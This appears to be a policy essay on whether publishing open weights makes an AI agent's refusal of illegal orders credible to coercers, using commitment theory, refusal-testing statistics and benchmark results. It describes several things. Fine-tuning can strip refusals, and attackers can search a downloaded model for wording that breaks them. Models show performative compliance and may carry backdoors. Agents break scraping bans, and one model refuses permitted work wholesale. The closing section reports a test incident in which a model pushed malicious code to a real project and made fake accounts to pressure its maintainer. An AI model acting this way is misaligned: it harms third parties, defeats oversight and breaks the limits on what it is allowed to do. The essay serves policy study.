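# Open model weights and the credibility of an AI agent's refusal to break the law

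## Agents that refuse illegal orders, and what it means to publish their weights

An AI agent is a system that acts through a computer as well as writing text. It can log in to accounts, search files, send messages and move money. A law-following agent is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An agent's principal is the person, company or government office it acts for and normally takes instructions from.

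The idea of machines that obey rules goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but the current version comes from legal scholarship. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and, in high-stakes settings, require developers to design agents that keep those duties. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that someone would first have to translate each legal rule into code. The article drops that assumption because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly and reason about them. They have also become better at this. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

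### What the agent refuses, and why someone has to build the refusal in

A law-following agent is still loyal to its principal, but it carries out instructions only within the law, much as a human agent's duty to obey under ordinary agency law covers only lawful instructions. It refuses an order to break into someone's email account. If the principal tells it to find out what a competitor charges, it does so without breaking into the competitor's systems.

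O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an agent obeys the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs). They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to an agent that sometimes runs a legal risk. They leave to later research which laws should bind the agent and how strictly.

They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but has no such limit. A henchman breaks the law when doing so would benefit its principal. It otherwise obeys the law, much as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit because being stopped would be far worse than arriving a few minutes later.

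Many human staff respect the law, and most fear being caught breaking it. An agent trained only to do what its principal intends has neither motive by default. The workshop proceedings list what is missing: fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of lawsuits and congressional hearings, and ordinary personal morality. A court can still punish the principal, but that affects the agent's conduct only through its concern for the principal's interests, which a henchman already weighs when deciding whether to break the law. The constraint therefore has to come from the agent's design. The article borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig between laws that threaten a penalty afterwards, as a speeding fine does, and "architecture" that makes the unwanted act harder in the first place, as a speed bump does.

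The article treats government as the setting where this matters most. An agent in public service might start legal proceedings, read tax records and intelligence files, decide who is eligible for benefits, or give orders to soldiers and police. Penalties after the fact are also weakest there, because immunity rules shield governments and their officials from many lawsuits. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to punish a prisoner for a disrespectful remark. The pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for this, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state in the example has immunity.

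There is also a political argument for agents that refuse illegal orders. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that obey illegal orders would make that obstacle smaller.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof, before deployment, that government AI agents carrying out surveillance, prosecution or imprisonment will follow the law. It suggests that Congress make its funding conditional on that proof. The paper takes no strong position on agents in private hands, where police and civil courts already provide some protection.

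### Orders and threats

All of this mainly concerns illegal commands from principals. The article's core demand is that agents follow the law even when their principals have "instructed or incentivized" them to do otherwise. The threats it describes are made by agents. In one scenario a criminal gang's agent extorts $90,000 in cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old, and elsewhere the article warns that AI henchmen might intimidate judges, jurors and legislators. It makes no argument about outsiders who threaten a law-following agent to make it do something illegal.

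A further argument starts from the idea that an agent that refuses to hand over a file on command need not hand it over under threat either. If the person making the threat knows this in advance, the threat may not be worth making.

An agent's lack of fear of punishment also changes how it can be threatened. Threats work on a human clerk because the clerk has a job, a body and a family to lose. An agent has none of these, so a threat has to target something else, such as the principal's computers or the people the principal serves.

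An agent that refuses illegal commands won't necessarily refuse to break the law under threat, though. Criminal law in many countries excuses some acts that people commit under threat of death or serious injury. None of the ten questions in the article's research agenda covers whether a law-following agent should be able to rely on a similar excuse. With that excuse, an agent could give in to the worst threats, so anyone who wants protection against threats has to settle the matter explicitly.

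A more general doubt is whether the refusal is real. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on agents but questions whether developers can make the agents keep them. She worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during evaluation and differently once oversight weakens. She points to experiments in which capable models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the related problem that a model might contain a backdoor, which would let a user switch off the lawful behaviour by entering a secret phrase.

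Both doubts matter for threats and illegal orders. A coercer who suspects that the refusal is for show has reason to keep pushing, and a developer's assurance that the refusal is real is weak evidence, because the developer would say the same thing either way. Outsiders need a way to check for themselves, and how much they can check depends a good deal on whether they can obtain the model.

### Weights, and who can change them

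A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, and they determine how the model behaves, including what facts it can supply, how it writes and which requests it declines. To keep the model from disclosing confidential records, for example, the developer trains it until it tends to decline such requests. This tendency, called its refusal disposition, is spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned, rather than written in the file as a separate rule.

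Researchers usually measure an agent's disposition to refuse illegal orders by making an illegal request many times and calculating the share of attempts in which the agent carries it out. This share is called the compliance rate. It refers to compliance with the request, not the law, so a good law-following agent has a low compliance rate.

Developers release models in two main ways. A company can keep the weights private and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) explains, the company can then update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone with enough computing power to download, run, study, alter and pass on, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

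Open models are a serious option for a public body. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they tend to trail the best closed models by only several months. An organisation that runs one on its own machines also keeps its data in-house and does not depend on a supplier's goodwill. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the access that permits more open research and testing also creates more potential for misuse and exposes more to attackers.

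Part of the reason is that some safeguards sit outside the weights. A company that offers a model as a service can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a private copy can leave the filters off. The copy still contains whatever the developer trained into the weights, but the person running it can change those too.

The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. This has legitimate uses. A city, for example, might fine-tune a model on its own forms and letters so that it fills them in correctly. But someone can also choose examples that remove the model's refusals, producing what this report calls a stripped copy. The original file and all other copies of it stay the same.

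It matters here whether a model is unwilling or unable to do something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists safeguards of both kinds. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous skill, or they can train the model to refuse to use that skill. If a model has never learned how to culture a pathogen, a coercer who removes all its refusals still gains little, unless they can also teach it the missing biology.

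Developers cannot prevent most of the illegal acts that worry O'Keefe and colleagues by making an agent incapable of them. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person takes the same skill as sending it to the right one, so an agent that could not do the first would be useless for the second. The safeguard has to be the model's refusal to do something it is able to do, and fine-tuning can alter that refusal.

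An agent can also be unable to follow an illegal order because it lacks access, regardless of its weights. For example, it cannot disclose records that it cannot open. The deployed copy of the model, which does the actual job, has permissions, accounts and records that no other copy has. A stripped copy on a stranger's laptop may comply with an order to hand over a city's files, but it has no access to them. To get the files, the coercer must change what the deployed copy does, replace it with a stripped copy, or reach the records without going through the agent.

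### The benefits agent and its four coercers

Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI agent to take applications, check incomes, decide routine cases and write to applicants. For this work, the agent has access to a database of names, addresses, earnings, medical conditions and household members. The developer of the underlying model trained it to refuse illegal orders and published its weights for anyone to download.

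Suppose somebody now presses the agent to hand over the confidential records of certain recipients, and that the disclosure would be plainly illegal. This second assumption sets aside the real difficulty that governments have some power to say what the law means. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require federal agents to refuse an interpretation the president issues.

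A coercer is anyone who uses threats, pressure or commands to get the agent to break the law. Four kinds of coercer could want the city's records, and they differ mainly in what they can access.

- An outsider who can only send messages. This might be a man looking for a former partner who has moved away. He writes to the agent through the same public channel as any applicant and says that he will attack the city's computers unless he gets her address. He can download the published model and practise on it at home, but he cannot alter the copy that the city runs.
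- The agent's own principal. The director of the benefits office orders the agent to produce a list of recipients who have campaigned against the mayor. The director has a legitimate claim to the agent's obedience in nearly everything else, and may also have the power to fine-tune the deployed copy, replace it with another model, or open the database without it.
- A thief or other holder of the weights. With a closed model this person would have to break into the developer's systems or bribe an employee. With an open one, a download is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues consider legal duties for people who possess lawless agents, and suggest that possession could mean holding the weights. The holder can do anything at all to a private copy, but the copy comes without the city's database.
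- A government that can compel the developer. A national security service that wants the records might leave the city alone and go to the company that trained the model. It could order the company to weaken the refusals in the next version and to keep quiet about it, and then wait for the city to install the update.

Publishing the weights gives all four of them the same file. Anyone can then test whether the refusal holds, and anyone who runs a copy can remove it. The man with the threat may learn from his own tests that the agent will not give in, or he may find wording that works. The director may find a copy without the refusal already available to download. The security service may find that outsiders can compare the new version with the old one. Does openness strengthen or weaken the agent's refusal against each of them?

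## How a refusal known in advance can deter a threat

Many bank vaults have a time lock, which keeps the door shut until a set hour whatever the staff do. Until that hour, the clerk cannot open the door, so a robber gets nothing by threatening her. If he knows about the lock beforehand, he has no reason to threaten her, so her inability to open the door makes her safer.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) used the time lock to illustrate how people can sometimes protect themselves by giving up a choice. Some trucks carried a sign telling thieves that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Before speaking to a driver, police officers wrote the car's licence number on a numbered ticket that they could not erase, so the driver gained nothing by threatening them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) added an old English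 law that made it a serious crime to pay off pirates on the coast. Pirates who expect nobody to pay have less reason to come. This example is the closest to a law-following agent, because in both cases the law forbids giving in.

A refusal can deter a threat only if the coercer learns of it before committing to the threat. Schelling pointed out that being stubborn is no use once a messenger arrives with a threat that the other side is already committed to carrying out. If a robber doesn't know that a vault has a time lock, the lock still protects the money, but he may shoot the clerk who can't open it.

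The commitment must also be hard for anyone else to undo. Schelling imagined a man who is willing to pay $20,000 for a house but makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has to accept $16,000 unless she finds the third person and pays him a little to cancel the bet. An AI agent's refusal has the same weakness if somebody can retrain the agent.

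Unlike a clerk who cannot open a time-locked vault, the benefits agent could send the records but refuses to. It is more like a clerk who knows the combination and will not use it under any pressure. Schelling thought that real obstinacy could also deter a threat, as long as the other side recognised it. If they did not recognise it and went ahead with the threat, both sides would lose.

### When a threat pays

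Take a gang that wants the city's benefits records and could sell them for an amount G. Making a believable threat against the city's computers costs the gang K, which includes the work of getting into them and the risk of arrest. The gang thinks the agent will hand over the records with probability q. It expects to gain qG, so it makes the threat only if

qG > K

If the records are worth $1,000,000 and the threat costs $20,000, the gang breaks even when q, its chance of getting the records, is 2%. At 5%, it expects to make $50,000, or $30,000 after costs. At 1%, it expects to make $10,000, a loss of $10,000 after costs, so it stays away. The refusal can therefore deter this gang without being perfect.

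How reliable the refusal must be depends on the value of the prize and the cost of making the threat. For records worth $10 million, the break-even chance that the agent gives in falls to 0.2%. Cheaper threats lower it much further. A gang that sends the same message to thousands of offices at $20 each, and could gain $1 million from any one of them, makes money if the chance is above 0.002%.

Also, q is the chance of success across all the attempts the coercer makes for the price K, while the compliance rate applies to a single attempt. If an agent complies with one illegal request in a thousand, and K buys a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%, well over the 2% that would deter the gang.

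Exceptions to the refusal make the agent more likely to give in to threats that fit them. If the agent may give in when someone's life is at stake, a gang has a reason to threaten someone's life.

Finally, deterrence depends on q, the gang's estimate of the chance that the agent will give in, and that estimate may be wrong. If the gang puts q at 10%, it may attack even though the agent would never give in. The agent's refusal would still protect the records, but not the city's computers. If the gang puts q at 1%, it will be deterred even if the agent would actually give in half the time.

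### Going around the refusal

The coercer may also have a way to avoid the refusal altogether, by putting a stripped copy in the agent's place or using one somewhere else. Let s be the chance that this gets the coercer what they want, and S its total cost, including the cost of obtaining the stripped copy and getting it into position. This route pays if sG > S. The refusal protects the city only if neither route pays, that is, if qG is no more than K and sG is no more than S. A q of zero does no good if the second route is profitable. (A later section takes up what it costs to strip a model.)

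The values of s and S depend heavily on whether the coercer wants the agent's skill or its access.

Suppose the gang wants letters that imitate the benefits office, to trick people into revealing their bank details. Writing them takes skill with official prose, which any capable copy of the model has. The gang can remove the refusals from a copy at home and never contact the city. Here s is close to one, S is small, and the refusal of the city's own agent is irrelevant.

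A stripped copy on the gang's own computers can't get it the records or do anything that depends on the agent's authority. It can write a perfect letter approving a payment, but the city will not pay on it. To use the second route, the gang would have to get its copy into the city's systems. If the attempt cost $50,000 and had a 1% chance of success, the expected payoff would be $10,000, leaving an expected net loss of $40,000. A gang that could replace the agent could probably also copy the database directly, without needing the stripped copy.

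The director of the benefits office, by contrast, may be able to order the replacement as routine maintenance. If replacement costs $10,000 and works nine times in ten, and success is worth $1,000,000 to her, her expected gain is $890,000. She loses almost nothing by asking the agent first, so a low q is unlikely to stop her from asking. The agent's refusal is mainly an inconvenience to her, unless something else makes replacement risky or difficult.

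Publishing the weights affects both routes. It lets the coercer estimate q more accurately and sometimes find wording that raises it. It also makes a stripped copy easier to get, which lowers S. But for a coercer who wants the records, most of S may come from the difficulty of getting that copy into the city's systems, which publication does little to change.

### When the coercer cannot be certain

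Even a coercer who has the weights learns about the refusal through tests, and tests can mislead. Even small errors might matter a great deal. In the model in Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight error.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small game that shows why. A leader chooses left or right, and then a follower does the same. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

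| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 4.80 and 2.40 | 1.60 and 0.80 |
| Leader goes right | 6.40 and 3.20 | 3.20 and 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's choice does best by matching it. The leader therefore goes left and gets 4.80, rather than the 3.20 it would get if both went right.

Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader goes left, it will treat any report of "right" as a mistake and go left regardless. But then the leader can switch to right and collect 6.40. The follower can work this out too, so it can't be certain that the leader goes left. The only stable pair of definite choices is for both to go right, so the leader loses the benefit of moving first.

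A city could face the same problem if keeping its agent's refusal real cost money. If coercers were so sure of the refusal that they ignored their own tests, the city could save money by quietly letting the refusal lapse, but coercers would anticipate this.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showing that his conclusion depends on considering only definite choices. If players can randomise, there is always another equilibrium, which is close to the outcome under perfect observation when errors are small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% errors, the leader in this equilibrium goes left 99% of the time.

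Students who played the game for money behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders went left in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly acted as if the report were accurate, and leaders learned to expect this.

This is encouraging, but the theory does not guarantee it. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several ways in which players might learn or imitate one another, and under nearly all of them the players could reach an outcome where the leader has no advantage. The problem also arises when observation is accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small charge for looking leaves the players no better off than if looking were impossible,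 because a follower who already knows what they would see will not pay to see it. Commitment regains its value once the players are less than fully rational.

The most alarming part of this argument probably doesn't apply to AI agents. The argument assumes that the follower is certain what the leader has done before seeing any evidence, which will rarely be true of a coercer. Some developers train refusals well and others badly, so a coercer starts out uncertain and can learn something from even an imperfect test result.

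An invented example shows what a good test would change. Suppose nine in ten agents of some kind never comply, and the tenth complies half the time. If a gang cannot tell them apart, q is 5% for each agent. With the earlier prize and cost, the gang threatens all of them and nets an average of $30,000 per agent. If it can test each model first, it threatens only the tenth, and its average across all ten rises to $48,000 per agent before the cost of testing. It would therefore pay up to $18,000 per agent for the test.

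If instead only one agent in fifty is weak, q is 1% without tests, and the gang threatens nobody. If tests cost less than $9,600 per agent, the gang uses them to find the weak agents and threatens those. Testing spares agents whose refusal is real when coercers would otherwise doubt it, but harms weak agents when coercers would otherwise assume they were like the rest.

### Contracts rewritten in secret

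All of this assumes that the city runs the same agent the coercer tested. Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. A company might hire a negotiator under a contract that rewards toughness, hoping that the other side will give way. This works only if the other side knows about the contract and believes it is still in force.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract outsiders cannot see does not work as a commitment when both the employer and agent have the same preferences about income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them. He added that these conditions typically fail. Terms that the employer wrote only to motivate the agent, or to share risk, may then also bind the agent credibly in dealings with others.

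Caillaud, Jullien and Picard looked in 1995 at contracts that the parties announce publicly and can then renegotiate in secret. This is the closest match to an agent with open weights, where the published file is like the announced contract and the deployed copy is like the contract in force. They found that an announcement can still influence rivals, depending on how the agents' actions affect one another and how much the rivals' actions matter to each employer. These conditions come from competition between firms and do not apply directly to threats against a benefits office, but the problem of secret changes does. A gang could test the published model ten thousand times and still have no direct evidence about what the city is running.

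Retraining a model is in one way easier than renegotiating with a human agent, who has to agree to the new terms and may remember the old ones. Retraining doesn't require the model's consent, and the people who write to it may not notice the change.

Katz's exception gives some reason for hope, however. The city chose a law-following agent for reasons other than deterring gangs. It has to answer for unlawful disclosures, and its staff might object to a change that permitted them. A gang that understands this may believe the agent will refuse, even without seeing the deployed copy, because the city would want to keep the refusal anyway. This doesn't work when the director is the coercer, because she wants the refusal removed.

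### Programs that read each other's code

A more optimistic line of research assumes complete transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains that cooperation is stable when both players submit a very short program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Neither player can then gain by submitting something else.

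DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a criticism by Peters and Szentes that this trick is brittle, because programs of this sort cooperate only with the exact programs they are written to recognize. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* makes the more basic objection that the argument doesn't specify which strategies each player has available, and that once these are specified, no game has perfectly observable strategies.

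Open weights provide far less transparency than this. Anyone can read Tennenholtz's program and see what it will do, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, though they can run it and watch. DiGiovanni and Clifton described full mutual transparency as beyond the systems of 2023. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, attributes the difficulty to developers making progress mostly by training in ever larger and more complex environments, and less by working out the principles of intelligence. The resulting systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are.

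The agent's task is simpler in that it does not need to read the coercer's code, because it refuses no matter who is asking. As in this research, though, the code someone reads must be the code that runs, and there is a risk that a reader might find more in it than the refusal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the second point with two countries on the edge of war. One has a strong army and could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm this. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could attack. It may therefore keep them out, and the two end up fighting. Their solution is a device that discloses information only to a counterpart that has made a suitable commitment. A developer that publishes weights cannot restrict disclosure in this way. A gang that downloads the model to check whether the refusal is real can also use it to look for wording that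 breaks the refusal.

### Threats that come anyway

A coercer can make commitments too. Schelling described two people bargaining by letter who each sign a final offer before the other's arrives, which leaves them committed to incompatible positions. Similarly, a gang could set up software that will attack the city's computers on Friday unless the records arrive, and that the gang cannot stop. If the agent cannot give in, the attack happens. Leskelä notes more generally that better ways of making commitments also make threats more workable.

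The city has an advantage because it can commit first. Once it has publicly said it will refuse, a gang that then commits itself to carrying out its threat only makes the damage certain. A gang that checks the city's position therefore has a good reason not to commit itself. A gang that never checks is harder to deter, and so is one that has sent the same automated threat to every city in the country.

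It also matters what carrying out the threat does for the gang. If the gang always follows through when refused, at a further cost C, the threat pays only if

qG > K + (1 − q)C

With C at $100,000 and the other figures as before, the break-even point rises from 2% to about 11%, so the refusal deters more easily. But an attack may also benefit the gang by frightening the next victim. If attacking this city brings the gang a net benefit of $30,000 in later ransoms, that covers the $20,000 cost of the threat even when q is zero, and even a fully credible refusal won't deter the gang.

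Other gangs may look for someone easier to threaten, such as a human clerk with access to the same database who might give in three times in ten. At the same prize and cost, threatening the clerk is worth $280,000 on average, and the agent's perfect record does not protect the recipients whose addresses the gang sells. Schelling noted that employers can protect watchmen and police officers by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs. A benefits office could likewise require two people to approve any bulk export of records. The law against paying pirates covered every victim at once, so pirates could not look for one who was still free to pay.

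Of the people who are easier to coerce than the agent, the director is the most dangerous target, because a gang that frightens her into helping gains her power over the agent, including the power to replace it with a copy whose refusals have been removed.

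## Testing refusals by running the published model

A gang deciding whether to threaten the city needs to estimate q, the chance that the agent will hand over the records. If the developer has published the weights, the gang can simulate a benefits office on its own computers and ask the model for records. The city, a newspaper or a claimants' association can run the same test.

### From a downloaded file to a compliance rate

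Developers often release several models under similar names, so the tester first chooses one version and records exactly which file they downloaded. They also record the settings they use, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same request.

The tester then builds the agent's setting, which for the benefits agent includes a database of invented recipients, tools for searching it and sending messages, and standing instructions like the city's. The model needs the tools to be able to disclose a file rather than only talk about doing so.

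The tester then writes the requests. Some are illegal, such as the director's request for a list of recipients who campaigned against the mayor. Each illegal request needs a similar but lawful counterpart, such as a request from the director for a list of recipients whose payments are late. Without the lawful requests, a useless agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The tester also varies the wording, the person asking and the reason given.

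Finally, the tester runs many trials, resetting the database each time. The tester scores what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent could send the file and then write that it cannot share confidential information.

The result of a refusal test can depend on how the answers are scored. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models and varied how they presented each request. The presentation made a significant difference in 1 of 140 comparisons when they scored the answers by searching for keywords, and in 21 when they had another language model read the answers.

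### What a company's service does not offer

Outsiders can test a closed model through the company's service, but the company can change the model without telling them. If results differ between March and June, the tester may not know whether the model changed or the first result was luck. A downloaded copy of an open model stays the same until someone alters it.

A company can also limit how much a customer uses the model, or close the account. A tester who sends 15,000 requests for confidential records looks much like an attacker. Testing through a company's service can also be expensive. For *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) spent $7,815.90 on about 334,000 requests to six models through a commercial service. They ran only one trial per website for each prompt, partly because of the cost. Nobody can ban a tester from a private copy, though the tester still has to pay for computing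 power.

Anyone running an open model can read all the reasoning it writes before it acts. They can also run it without the company's filters to see how much of the refusal comes from training.

Publishing the weights matters for credibility mainly because a suspicious person can repeat the developer's test. If a developer reports that its agent never complied with an illegal request in 15,000 trials, and publishes the weights, the requests and the scoring rules, a gang can run the trials itself or write harder ones.

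### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent refuses in all n trials. Its true compliance rate, p, may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model refuses in all n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that it complies less than about 3/n of the time. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.) So 150 trials with no compliance support a claim that the rate is below 2%, and 15,000 support a claim that it is below 0.02%.

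These bounds are for a single attempt. A coercer who makes m independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

which rises quickly with m:

| Clean trials | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 87% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 0.2% |

The gang in the earlier example broke even at a 2% chance of success. If its $20,000 pays for only one attempt, 150 clean trials bring the upper bound on its chance of success down to 2%. If the money pays for 100 attempts, the tester needs 15,000 clean trials, or 150,000 for the $10 million records.

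The gang will act on its best guess of the compliance rate rather than the upper bound, and that guess depends on what it believed before testing. Suppose it began by treating every rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. After 150 trials in which the model always refused, it should still expect a 40% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It would need about 4,900 such trials to lower that chance to 2%. A gang that already thought well of the developer would need fewer.

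A single failure in 15,000 trials raises the upper bound only slightly, from 0.02% to about 0.03%. But the gang now has a request that worked once, and it can send that request to the city instead of a typical one.

All of this assumes independent trials, and ten repeats of one request give a tester less information than ten different requests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 requests, repeating each request ten times. Only 60 of the requests were written by hand, and the rest were rewordings of those. For one model, Qwen3 8B, treating all the trials as independent puts the share of lawful actions between 49.5% and 55.9%. Allowing for related trials widens the range to 44.5% to 60.8%.

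The wider range is about two and a half times the size of the narrower one, so the trials provided roughly as much information as a sixth as many independent trials would have. If trials of the benefits agent were correlated to the same degree, a 2% bound would require nearly 1,000 clean trials instead of 150.

### What testers have found

Published tests of whether agents obey the law have mostly found failure rates far too high for these bounds to matter. Those tests used general-purpose models rather than agents built to follow the law.

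Lichkovski and colleagues tested whether agents choose lawful means for ordinary tasks. In one scenario, the agent works for a European car insurer, and an employee asks it to summarize a dashcam video, including the relevant sounds. The agent may extract horns and collision noises, but the researchers count switching on voice detection as a breach of EU data protection law. Other scenarios cover clinical research, copyright, competition, hiring and consumer pricing.

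The seven models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the scored trials. Adding the text of the relevant law to the instructions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest, made almost no difference.

Parts of the design may have affected these scores. The insurer instructed the agent to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask permission before using its tools, which probably encouraged it to collect too much. The researchers also discarded trials in which the agent did not use the tool they considered necessary, so an agent got no credit for declining a task altogether.

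Imperial and colleagues asked agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping and 269 that do not. A site counted as prohibiting scraping if the ban appeared in its terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Breaking such a ban is not always illegal, and the paper does not claim that it is.

With a neutral prompt that only named the site and the task, five of the six agents obeyed fewer than 5% of the prohibitions. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4.20, obeyed 11%. (The paper calls this the "compliance rate", meaning compliance with the prohibition, not the request.) People given the task obeyed 48.9% of the time. Under this prompt, people held back far more often than the agents, although the paper's abstract describes the two as comparable. Some of their restraint was general caution, since people also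 declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no prohibition.

Agents obeyed prohibitions much more often when the prompt included the legal texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then obeyed more than 70% of them. Links to the texts helped much less. GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service in 82.8% of those trials but obeyed in only 14.2%. Agents most often explained their scraping by saying that robots.txt allowed it, which ignored the terms of service.

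The prompt closest to an illegal order told the agent to ignore the site's rules. Given that prompt, Claude declined to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also 98.5% of the sites that permitted it. Refusing nearly everything would deter a gang just as well as refusing only illegal orders. But a city could not run a benefits office with such an agent, and would soon loosen its restrictions or replace it.

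A third benchmark, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), gives the clearest comparison of open and closed models. It asked agents to choose a picture for a web page, a piece of merchandise or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and the rest were under copyright, which the agent could find out by reading a notice attached to the file. The researchers ran 240 trials for each combination of task, prompt and setting, and gave the same tasks to 176 people.

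The table gives the share of trials in which each group did the prohibited thing. Ranges run from the best result to the worst.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues: ordinary tasks | 47.3–61.9% (five models) | 44.7–50.5% (two models) | Not tested |
| Imperial and colleagues: neutral prompt | Over 95% (one model) | 89% to nearly 100% (five models) | 51.1% |
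| Imperial and colleagues: told to ignore the site's rules | 90.5% (one model) | 0.3–99.4% (five models) | Not tested |
| Hui and colleagues: neutral prompt | 44.6–50.4% (four models) | 37.9–44.2% (seven models) | 33.3–40.0% |
| Hui and colleagues: told not to worry about licences | 51.7–66.7% (four models) | 19.6–37.5% (seven models) | 46.2–50.0% |

Only the last row shows a wide gap. When the user dismissed licensing, every closed model chose copyrighted pictures less often than under the neutral prompt, and every open model chose them more often. An open model with this tendency would make a poor law-following agent, because its principal could make it more likely to break the law just by saying that the law doesn't matter.

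Openness itself may not be the cause. Hui and colleagues suggest that the closed models may have safety filters that override such instructions. They ran the open models on their own processors, so they may have compared open models that had only their trained refusals with closed models that also had a company's filters. In the other two benchmarks, the open and closed groups overlap or the only open model falls within the range of the closed ones.

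These results give less reason to hope that publishing weights will make refusals credible. Inspecting a model can show that it won't refuse as easily as it can confirm that it will. If most agents are weak, a gang that tests them will mostly find agents it can target.

The same models might refuse a request for a stranger's address much more firmly than they avoid a copyrighted photograph. The city can test this before the gang does and, if the refusal proves weak, choose another model or train the refusal further.

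### Why a clean result can mislead

The 3/n bound covers only requests like the ones in the test. A tester who writes 15,000 variations on a polite request for records learns little about how the model would respond to a forged court order. Coercers will look for requests that nobody thought to test, including threats, which a later section covers. Ordinary trials would also miss a hidden backdoor.

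The results also depend on the agent's tools and instructions. Many of the models in *Copyright-Bench* chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often when the researchers removed the copyright notices, and several also did worse under the neutral prompt when they could search the web. In the scraping tests, the same model could go from almost never obeying to usually obeying, depending on whether the prompt included the legal texts.

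An outsider testing the benefits agent has to guess at the city's instructions and tools, so the test could show a refusal where the deployed agent would comply, or the reverse. The city could publish its instructions and tools, but this would also help the gang practise.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met a version of this problem in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, to accept it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's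 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

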